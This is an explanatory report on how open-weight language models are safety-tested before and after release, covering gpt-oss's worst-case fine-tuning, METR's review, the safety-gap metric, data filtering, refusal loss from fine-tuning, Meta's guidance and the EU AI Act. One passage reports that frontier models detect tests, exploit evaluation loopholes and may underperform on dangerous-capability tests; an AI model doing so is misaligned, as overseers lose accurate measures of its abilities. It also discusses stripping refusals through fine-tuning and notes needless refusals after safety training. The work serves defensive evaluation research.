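Wallace and colleagues admit that they did not train the rival open models in the same way, and that they are therefore underestimating what those models could do at worst. OpenAI's comparison was

measured addition = gpt-oss after training − best rival as released

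when the question of marginal risk calls for

true addition = gpt-oss after training − best rival after training

Training a rival model can only raise the best score a tester gets from it, so if gpt-oss is tested after training and its rivals only as released, the measured gain from releasing gpt-oss is at least as large as the true gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 50 after training, while the best rival scores 47 as released but would score 52 with the same training. OpenAI would report that its release adds three points, when it adds nothing.

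The error therefore biases the study against releasing gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about the release more secure. But the study is less useful for judging how dangerous open models already were in August 2025, because the rival's 47 is too low and nobody in the study measured the 52.

A release could also matter for reasons other than its scores. Wallace and colleagues mention that one model might be easier to run or fine-tune than another, or make up fewer facts, and their comparison doesn't measure any of this. A model that scores no higher than DeepSeek R1 but runs on cheaper hardware would be available to more people.

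### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release (METR, 2025). OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. METR did not test gpt-oss or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, helped to bring out or measure dangerous capabilities, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reports that it adopted nine. METR's table shows eight adopted and one partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

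| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA more thoroughly | Found that an earlier version gave scores that were too high, fixed it and retested every model |
| Train on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show whether more computing at test time raises scores | Published plots, for biology and for hacking |
| State what the imagined attacker has | Published the assumptions |
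| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" | Explained its use of ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

The first row alone justified the review, because the ProtocolQA scores had been wrong and whether a model counted as High might depend on that test. METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests.

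The last row affects OpenAI's whole argument for release, which depends on o3 being below High. OpenAI hasn't published what a model would have to score to reach that level. It described the decision as a "holistic process" that also includes threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. An outsider can check that the trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but has to trust OpenAI about the rest.

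METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions. It did remove a reference to how the published paper differed from the draft on thresholds, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

Even with these conditions, the review changed how OpenAI ran the experiment, and readers know a good deal about what OpenAI declined to do. They would have learned less about the method from an outside test of the finished model.

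### The safety gap

OpenAI's study is a large project about one model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, propose a much simpler number that testers can compute for many models. They work with FAR.AI, a research organisation. They multiply what a model knows by how often it will help:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in the biology part of WMDP, the public multiple-choice set on hazardous subjects. For compliance, the researchers took WMDP questions that Llama Guard classed as dangerous, rewrote them so that they needed a written answer, and counted how often the model complied. The safety gap is the difference that losing the safeguards makes:

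safety gap = (accuracy × compliance) without safeguards − (accuracy × compliance) with safeguards

The evaluation used five Llama instruct models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two smallest came from Llama 3.2 and the rest from Llama 3.1. Larger models answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The released versions tended to refuse the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards mostly complied, and the gap between them widened with model size.

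Some of that trend follows from the arithmetic. In an invented example, compliance rises from 20% to 90% in both a small model and a large one. The small model's accuracy is 40% and the large one's is 80%.

| | Effective capability with safeguards | Effective capability without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Large model | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The large model's gap is twice as wide, even though its safeguards were no weaker, because it contains more knowledge that refusals can withhold. A wider gap in a larger Llama model is therefore not evidence that Meta did worse safety training on it.

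Lucky guesses also distort the comparison. On four-option questions, 40% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 20% of the answers, and 80% to knowing about 73%. When these figures replace the raw scores, the large model's gap is nearly four times as wide as the small one's, so raw scores can understate how quickly the gap grows.

Another reason the product is a rough estimate is that accuracy is measured on the whole question set, but compliance only on the dangerous questions. If a model is less accurate on the dangerous questions than on the others, multiplying the two averages overstates its capability.

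The figure without safeguards matters more than the gap when deciding whether to release weights. Suppose a third imaginary model has 80% accuracy and complies 90% of the time from the start. Its safety gap is zero because it has no safeguards to lose, but its effective capability is 0.72, as high as that of the large model in the table. The gap is useful for showing how far the ordinary safety test of a released model would have misled readers.

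Dombrowski and colleagues built the measure for chat models and say that base models may need a different set-up. A base model has no safety training to lose, so its "before" figure would mean little. The hypothetical attacker in OpenAI's study also started from a model that OpenAI had already post-trained. Meta published both base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, and an attacker could start from whichever worked better, so a worst-case test of such a release should try both.

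### Removing the knowledge before training

If a model's refusals can be removed, a developer might prefer to filter hazardous text out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. Removing the refusals would then not make that knowledge available.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) state the claim in the title of their paper, *Deep Ignorance: Filtering Pretraining Data Builds Tamper-Resistant Safeguards into Open-Weight LLMs*. Tse and colleagues cite several recent studies that support it. Models trained on filtered text withstood harmful fine-tuning much better than models whose developers had added safeguards after pre-training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. The framework describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available. It reports that "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, tends to hide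 the knowledge instead of removing it.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to suggest the opposite. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters, which remove harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test the effect of that cut, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scores about the same on general benchmarks but was trained without the cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did no worse on biology than o4-mini, although it should have if the cut had worked.

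The two findings don't really conflict, because OpenAI's comparison tested something much milder. Textbooks and papers repeat one another, so when half the text is removed, most of the facts in it probably also appear in the half that remains. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the weapons filter. gpt-oss and o4-mini also differed in more than their biology text, and any other difference could have hidden a small effect. The result is good evidence that a developer can't make a model safe in biology by removing only part of the biology text, but it doesn't show whether strict filtering would work for a model as strong as gpt-oss.

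Because halving the biology text made so little difference, OpenAI inferred that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more general biology might not gain much either. The researchers are less confident about the weapons material that the filter removed, and list it among the things that might have raised the model's scores above what they measured.

Even when filtering keeps a model from storing hazardous information, the model can still use that information if someone supplies it through a search tool or a collection of documents, as Tse and colleagues note. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its biology tests because earlier work had shown that browsing raised scores considerably. A tester who wants to know what filtering achieves should therefore test the filtered model both with and without a browser.

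Researchers also don't yet know which text gives a model which ability. The knowledge needed for biological weapons is at least fairly specialised. Hacking is harder to separate out because it draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers. A model trained on no text about software flaws would probably also be worse at fixing them. Even in biology, a model that is "no worse on unrelated tasks" may be worse at related ones, which would matter to a vaccine laboratory looking for a model to build on.

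### How many developers run such tests

Few developers test open models in ways that suit open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the RAND Corporation in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four practices for open-weight models and use them to assess 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

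The review covers how developers evaluate their models, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Some may be too weak to help anyone do serious harm. But without suitable tests, outsiders have little basis for telling which.

Outsiders can't easily make up for the missing tests. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of open models exist, that more are released all the time, and that fine-tuning each one for a worst-case test takes a lot of computing. Platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules. The original developer is in a much better position because it already has the hardware and training software and can run the test before releasing the weights.

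#### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, which released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026, did run such a test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July that year, describes how the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to evaluate the models, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities.

| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Inkling (July 2026) |
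|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Biology and cybersecurity | A study of worst-case capabilities |
| Outside work | SecureBio tested biology; METR and others reviewed the method | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research tested the model |
| Standard for release | Existing open models, and OpenAI's High level | Existing open models |
| Developer's conclusion | May add a little in biology, no significant advance | Unlikely to add material risk |

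The Inkling tests were broader. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, Scale AI for general misuse, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming or sabotage. Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of self-harm. The company's own tests included harmful requests paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

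Much of this describes the model as released, which is useful to people building on Inkling because they inherit its default behaviour unless they change it. Only the fine-tuning study gives evidence about what a misuser could turn the weights into.

The two companies also used different standards. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival models and with a fixed level of danger, though it did not publish the details of that level. Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk to what open models already posed, and it reports that Inkling's results in its own tests were in line with those of other open models. Because the risk from open models had risen in the meantime, this standard allowed a more dangerous release in 2026 than it would have in 2025.

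The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

### What the tester doesn't try

Strictly, even a worst-case test that alters the weights gives only a lower bound on what a misuser could achieve because, as with any failed attempt to elicit a skill, someone else might succeed where the tester failed. Tse and colleagues describe these tests as giving a tighter upper bound, which is true only if no misuser does better than the tester.

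OpenAI's bound was probably strong in 2025, because its training methods were among the best anywhere and few criminals could have matched them. But the researchers list several limitations that might have kept the scores down. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple agent programs, although other research had found that more elaborate ones improve results. In addition, most of their biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

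Someone who wants to misuse a model may also have more time than OpenAI did. OpenAI was preparing a release, and METR could propose only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep working on them for years.

#### Who does the training

The result also depends on which attacker evaluators assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They say it would be a mistake to assess these groups separately, because a professional team can alter a model and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

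A team can raise the danger without intending any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then releases the new weights. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could start from those weights instead of OpenAI's. METR says this case fell outside OpenAI's definition of the attacker, so the study doesn't cover it.

#### What comes later

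Training methods keep improving after a model is published. Even a thorough test of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 could have used only the methods and training tasks that existed then, not the ones Z.ai later used to make GLM-5.3.

A developer therefore needs to leave a margin:

release only if C(after the tester's best attempt) + margin < danger threshold

Suppose the threshold is 70 on some test and the tester gets the model to 60. The remaining ten points have to cover everything the tester didn't try, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A tester could estimate a sensible margin by training an older model such as Llama 3.1 405B with today's methods and measuring how much higher it scores than it could with the methods of 2024. The rise over two years would give a rough idea of how much to allow for the next two.

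A model's behaviour can also make test results misleading. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model underperforms when it detects a dangerous-capability test, its score will understate what it can do, and the developer may not notice.

#### Release in stages

Because a developer can't recall open weights, the framework by Tse and colleagues divides models into three zones before release. The developer can publish a green-zone model in full because it would remain safe enough even if somebody fine-tuned it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to vetted users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the rest of society has to take all the remaining measures.

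Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes similar tiers, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems. Some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are now. The developer would still have to rely on every user who received the weights to keep them secure.

A developer that wrongly withholds a safe model can still release it later, but it can't take back a dangerous one. Thinking Machines Lab therefore suggests widening access step by step, for example by first letting people use or fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. It adds that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. This is a reason to wait in doubtful cases, though waiting also delays the people who would use the model to build those defences.

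## What fine-tuners take over from the original developer

Most people who fine-tune open weights train the model on harmless examples, such as code or customer emails, to make it better at one job. This can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into it, even when nobody intends that. The developer's safety results are for the model before fine-tuning, so whoever fine-tunes it becomes responsible for testing the new version.

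### Safety lost by accident

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model only for reproducing the example answers. If none of the examples is a refusal, nothing rewards refusing, and training the model to write good code may make it less likely to refuse. Refusals are easy to disturb if they depend on the first few tokens of a reply, as they did in the experiment with Olmo's openings.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on benign data could make it comply with more harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). In November 2026, Han and Takahashi looked for such damage in models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face (*Safety Direction Adapter*).

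Han and Takahashi's main audit covers nine versions of Llama 3.2 1B and five of Qwen3-1.7B. Each group includes the official instruct model as a reference, and the Llama group also includes Meta's pre-trained base. They ran 15 public benchmarks and combined the results into four scores out of 100. The table shows how many points each model scored below its group's instruct model, with a minus sign for a gain.

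| Model and its training | Resisting harmful requests | Refusing to help with hacking | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pre-trained base | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama, content-safety data | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Llama, code | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| Llama, function calls (APIGen) | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama, function calls (v2-FC) | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
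| Llama, refusals removed on purpose | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama, general instructions | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama, assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, competitive programming | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, guardrail model | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, harmful examples | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen, function calls | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

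On average, the Llama models lost 4.9 points on harmful requests. The Qwen models lost none, but they refused far more harmless requests, which lowered their score by 20.1 points.

The Llama average probably overstates the damage from fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's weights were from the instruct model's in one layer. The pre-trained base, the content-safety model and the coding model each differ by 18.3%, while the other five differ by less than 4%. The content-safety and coding models most likely started from Meta's base weights, so they never had Meta's safety training to lose. Without these two and the base, the average loss on harmful requests falls to 0.9 points, and the remaining five models refuse to help with hacking more often than the instruct model does.

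The Qwen programming model is a clearer case of accidental damage. Its training material was about programming contests, and its weights changed by only 1.9% in the layer measured, yet it lost 13.5 points on harmful requests. The Qwen model trained on harmful examples lost only 2.7 points, so a fine-tuner's intentions evidently did not reliably predict the result.

Small differences in the table mean little. Three language models judged the answers, and in a reliability check all three agreed on only about 22% of them. Every model tested also had a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which a real product might not have. Deliberately removing the refusals lowered the score by only 1.9 points, which is odd. Either the removal hardly worked or the tests were not very sensitive to it.

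Scores fell more consistently on knowledge and reasoning, where all twelve models did worse than their instruct model, ten of them by more than five points. A larger derivative, Llama 3.1 8B trained on coding exercises, lost 8.0 points on the average of the four scores.

### Putting safety back

Fine-tuners can also make a model safer with surprisingly little training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions with no added safety examples. They read 50 of its answers to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

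They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in. They made these by rewriting questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot as instructions, then using GPT-3.5 to generate safe answers, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the model's answers substantially less harmful. Its general ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, for instance, it scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

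Safety training also made the model needlessly cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts that sound a little like dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model was too cautious on more than half of these prompts. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind.

Training on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", gave less protection against direct instructions to write a burglary guide than training on examples phrased as instructions. A fine-tuner who collects safety examples in only one form may therefore leave the model less protected against requests in the other.

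The study began with a base model, so it shows how to add safety to a model that had none, which is a slightly different task from restoring what Meta put in. It also tested only direct requests, and Bianchi and colleagues expected expert attackers to get round the training. That weakness matters less to a business that just wants its customers to get safe answers.

Han and Takahashi propose a repair that needs no training at all. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the official instruct model and find the direction in its internal numbers that best separates the two. Call this direction v, a vector of length one. For a matrix of weights W, the patched matrix is

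W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW)

The patch multiplies the component of the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. The main version uses λ = 0.2 for the small models, which increases that component by a fifth. A fine-tuner can add the same patch to any derivative of the same instruct model and later remove it.

On average, the patch raised the Llama models' score on harmful requests by 8.5 points and lowered their score on harmless ones by 2.1. But it hardly changed the overall score of the Qwen programming model, which had fallen furthest among the Qwen models, and it slightly lowered the Llama coding model's overall score. Han and Takahashi advise anyone with a high-risk product to test it with and without the patch before release.

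### What Meta asks of builders

Meta says its foundation models are not for use in isolation, so it expects builders to do much of this work. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), in the edition for Llama 3.1, divides the work into four stages:

1. **Choose the use.** The builder works out who could come to harm and writes a content policy that sets out what the product may say.
2. **Align the model.** The builder prepares training data that represents the intended users, trains the model, tests it, and repeats this until the results are good enough.
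3. **Align the system.** The builder adds filters for prompts and answers, and checks that they work.
4. **Be open with users.** The builder tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, gives them a way to report bad answers, and reads the reports.

The content policy comes first because it determines how people label the training data and what the filters should block. Meta's example is a policy against helping with scams. A model that won't explain how a Ponzi scheme operates follows such a policy very strictly, but it may also refuse to explain how to avoid identity theft.

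In the second stage, Meta suggests red-teaming with subject experts and repeating the tests regularly. A builder who trains on personal data should check whether the model has memorised any of it. Meta also describes context distillation, a low-effort way to produce safety examples. The builder puts a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collects the answers, and trains the model on them. Anyone who starts from the base weights should tune them before use.

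#### The filters Meta supplies

For the third stage, Meta offers ready-made filters. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes two of them. Llama Guard 3, which filters prompts and answers, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model that covers eight languages. Prompt Guard checks only the model's input and classifies it as harmless text, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material from an untrusted source, such as a web page the assistant reads.

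Meta recommends training Prompt Guard further on data from the builder's application, and reports that developers find both tools most effective when they can adapt them. Adjusting and testing the filters therefore also falls to the builder. Meta warns that a simple list of banned words can block medical questions, because some words are sexual in one setting and clinical in another.

#### Languages and tools

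Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, and the April 2024 Llama 3 models support only English. Meta makes the builder responsible for any others. A model may write fluently in a language because its training data included some text in it, even if nobody has tested the model's safety in that language. Fluency therefore doesn't show that a language is safe to offer, and Meta suggests filtering out languages that aren't.

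Builders are also responsible for any outside tools they connect. If a model can search the web or run code, the builder has to check the services it uses and guard against harmful material passing to or from them.

### What Meta can enforce

Meta's licence for Llama 3 doesn't require anyone to follow the guide or run any safety tests. The licence does incorporate the acceptable use policy, so anyone who violates that policy also breaches the licence.

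| What Meta asks | Where it appears | Can Meta enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work through the four stages | Responsible Use Guide | No |
| Test and tune the model for the application | Model card | No |
| Show "Built with Meta Llama 3" and start a derivative's name with "Llama 3" | Licence | Yes, where the product is public |
| Get Meta's permission if the company had over 700 million monthly users at release | Licence | Yes, since few companies are that large |
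| Don't use Llama's output to improve other language models | Licence | Only if Meta can detect it |
| No unlicensed medical practice, and no use of health data without the legally required consent | Acceptable use policy | Only if Meta learns of it |
| Tell users about known dangers | Acceptable use policy | Only if Meta learns of them too |

Meta's main remedy is to end the licence, which does little against someone who runs the model on a private server.

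Llama's licence makes the builder bear the losses. Meta supplies the weights "as is" and makes the builder solely responsible for deciding whether they are suitable. If a third party sues Meta over a builder's use of Llama, the builder has to cover the claim. The builder carries this risk even without testing the model, although the law may divide liability differently.

The duty to disclose known dangers unintentionally favors builders who never test the product, because they know of fewer dangers and so have less to disclose.

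Chae, Kim and colleagues doubt that use policies bind many people (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many licences rest on copyright, which may not cover model weights at all because it requires a human author.

Llama's usage policy is more clearly binding than most, because it is part of the licence and Hugging Face asks people to review the conditions before they get access. Anyone who passes on a derivative must also include a copy of the licence. Alibaba's usage policy is less clearly binding on people who use its Qwen models. Alibaba publishes the policy on its website, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights with no limits on use.

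### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a small clinic wants an assistant to answer patients' messages about appointments, procedures and prescribed medicines. It takes the instruct version of Llama 3 8B from April 2024 and trains it on several thousand past exchanges between patients and staff. Few clinics would choose a model this old in late 2026, but the clinic and the original developer would divide the work in much the same way with a newer one.

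The clinic can rely on Meta for basic facts about the model, such as how much text it can take in and the March 2023 end date of its pre-training text. That text contains no drug warnings issued since then, so the clinic has to supply current leaflets itself, and training on old messages won't add the missing warnings.

A clinic that fine-tunes Llama 3 on messages about appointments can leave the weapons and hacking tests to Meta. Those messages are unlikely to teach the model either skill, and people who want to misuse Llama 3 can get the original weights without going through the clinic. Meta's benchmark scores were useful for choosing a model, but they don't measure the clinic's fine-tuned version.

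Most other things need testing again:

| What the clinic should test | Why Meta's results aren't enough |
|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | Fine-tuning may have weakened refusals, and Meta didn't test against the clinic's own policy |
| Needless refusals | Patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses, sex and self-harm |
| Medical accuracy | Every derivative in the audit had lost some knowledge |
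| Languages other than English | Meta tested the April models only in English |
| Leaks of patients' details | The patients' messages were not in Meta's training data |
| Filters | Meta built them for general use, and medical language may set them off |
| The link to the booking system | Meta has never seen it |

The clinic should give the same prompts to the original instruct model, because otherwise it can't tell what its own training changed. A hundred prompts will reveal only large differences. If about 5% of answers are bad, a difference must exceed roughly six percentage points to be significant under the formula Meta's hacking study used to compare two groups. With 400 prompts, the threshold is three points. Using the same prompts for both models should lower these thresholds somewhat.

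If the assistant handles 300 test questions about doses without giving a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At 200 such questions a day, it would give about two dangerous answers daily. The clinic would be wise to send questions about doses to a member of staff, whatever the test shows.

The clinic also has to stay within Meta's policy. It needs whatever rights and consent the law requires before it trains on patients' messages. The ban on unlicensed medical practice is less of a problem for a clinic than for a wellness app with no doctors, but the policy doesn't define when giving information becomes practising medicine.

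### What fine-tuners write down

The clinic might prefer to buy a medical model that another company has built from Llama. The clinic would then depend on that company's tests, and the first place to look for them is the model card.

Model cards for derivatives rarely include safety information. Han and Takahashi collected 3,353 fine-tuned versions and adapters of Llama 3.1 8B from Hugging Face, searched their cards for relevant keywords, and had a language model read the cards that remained.

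| What the card documents | Cards | Share of all 3,353 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 2,085 | 62 |
| Task | 1,878 | 56 |
| Training dataset | 815 | 24 |
| Safety intentions or measures | 324 | 10 |
| All four | 213 | 6 |

The 10% figure probably makes fine-tuners look more careful about safety than they are, because Han and Takahashi's notes on individual models record a safety note for models whose cards say that somebody has removed the refusals. A reassuring note also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. For example, the card of the Llama model that scored 14.2 points below the instruct model on harmful requests mentions content safety.

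Many of these derivatives are probably experiments that nobody else uses, so a missing safety section may do no harm. Omissions matter more in popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance information a card contained. The developer mattered more, and Meta and Google were among those that wrote the most.

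The 75.2% figure is also generous, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords. A card that says only that a model "may generate harmful content" passes such a search without reporting any test. They found that safety sections often consist of broad warnings like this. They also cite a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, which found similarly weak coverage of limitations and evaluation.

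Fine-tuners can't tell their users what the original developer never disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the 2025 edition of an index of foundation-model developers, gives Meta credit for disclosing how much training data it used for Llama 4 and how it acquired that data. It gives no credit for explaining how Meta processed the data or what share each language and subject made up. A clinic with Polish-speaking patients would want to know how much of the data was in Polish. For Llama 3, Meta did publish the rough shares of general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

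#### The proposed Safety Card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "Safety Card" for open-weight models. Developers would list the models they started from, any models used to generate training examples, and any AI feedback used in training. Benchmark scores would be optional. The card would describe how the model behaved under realistic misuse and where it failed, rather than state general principles.

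Emphasizing origins makes sense for derivative models. The Llama content-safety model's developers did not state plainly which weights they started from, so users have to infer from the model's own weights whether it ever had Meta's safety training.

Fine-tuners would still write the cards themselves, and they have reasons to leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. They also recommend keeping the card short, because research on nutrition labels and privacy notices suggests that mandatory disclosure can be costly without informing anyone.

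Their reply to the worry about cost is less convincing. They argue that model cards are for technically capable developers, who can make better use of disclosures than ordinary consumers can. That is true of a software company, but a clinic that has hired one contractor to fine-tune a model is closer to a consumer reading a nutrition label.

### Who should do the work

This arrangement leaves a lot of safety work to the people with the least money and technical knowledge. Meta has red teams, human annotators and large computing clusters, while the clinic may have a part-time IT manager. The arrangement is also wasteful, because thousands of fine-tuners will duplicate one another's work, often badly, when thousands of derivatives can benefit if Meta improves the safety of Llama 3.1 8B once.

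Meta argues that some risks are easier to deal with later, when the builder knows what the product is for. A clinic that fine-tunes a model, for example, knows which drugs it prescribes, which languages its patients speak and when a nurse is available to take over. Meta can't write a test for any of this. The clinic's doctors are also better than most machine-learning engineers at recognising dangerous answers about doses.

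Each argument is right about part of the work. The clinic should write the medical tests, because it has the necessary knowledge and the tests need little computing. It can also add safety examples, since Bianchi and colleagues needed only two GPUs and a few hundred examples. But the clinic shouldn't have to invent a general safety test for language models. Meta already has one, with thousands of prompts, and keeps it private. If Meta shared a version with fine-tuners, they could check whether they had damaged its safety training. Sharing it would take Meta little effort, but developers could then train on the prompts, which would gradually make the scores less informative.

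Public benchmarks can cover some of the missing tests, and a company that sells medical models to many clinics could spread the cost of testing among them. A clinic without the money or staff to test a fine-tuned model could instead run Meta's instruct weights unchanged and put its leaflets and instructions in the prompt. It would still have to test the medical answers, but Meta's results would at least apply to the weights it was using.

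## How the law divides duties between developers and fine-tuners

Under EU law, the clinic that trains Llama 3 on patients' messages has almost no duties as a model developer, even if the training has weakened the model's refusals. But it could have heavy duties as the maker of a medical product. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. The rules for models depend mostly on how much computing went into the training, while the strictest rules for systems depend on the system's purpose.

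*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The clinic has the last three roles.

### What the original developer owes

The Act's term for Llama and similar models is "general-purpose AI models". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

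A model's provider is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. This applies even if the model is free, and wherever the organisation is based. When Meta uploads weights to Hugging Face, Meta, not Hugging Face, is the provider.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that article, gives every provider four main duties:

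1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Article 53 makes developers record their evaluations without telling them which ones to run. The law asks for more when a model has "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission suggests the estimate

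C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models fall below the line.

Article 55 contains the extra duties. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold.

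A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Meta could make that case for Llama 3.1 405B, which many newer models now outperform. But a provider can't contest the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission treats a capable model with good safeguards as a risky model whose provider is managing the risk. This approach is sensible for open-weight models because their safeguards are easy to remove.

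### Openness and Llama's licence

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, the documentation and the information for builders. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions don't apply to any model with systemic risk, so Meta couldn't use them for the 405-billion-parameter model under any licence unless it got that classification lifted.

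The smaller Llama models qualify for the open-source exemption only if their licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission lists terms that would disqualify a licence, including a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. Llama's licence has such a requirement, set at 700 million users. The Commission's guidelines don't name Llama, but on this reading its licence doesn't qualify.

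Llama's acceptable use policy is harder to judge, because the Commission allows proportionate restrictions to protect public safety or fundamental rights. A ban on unlicensed medical practice might be allowed. The Llama 3 licence's ban on using the model's output to improve other language models would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

Meta must give builders documentation for Llama 3 8B, while a rival that releases a similar model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence may not have to. The Act makes this exception because published weights and usage information already make a model transparent. The Commission accepts that weights reveal little about the training data, so even open-source providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. The same reasoning should apply to evaluations, since the weights don't show which safety tests the developer ran. The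 exemption therefore removes a duty that would have helped the people who depend most on the original developer's results.

### The one-third line

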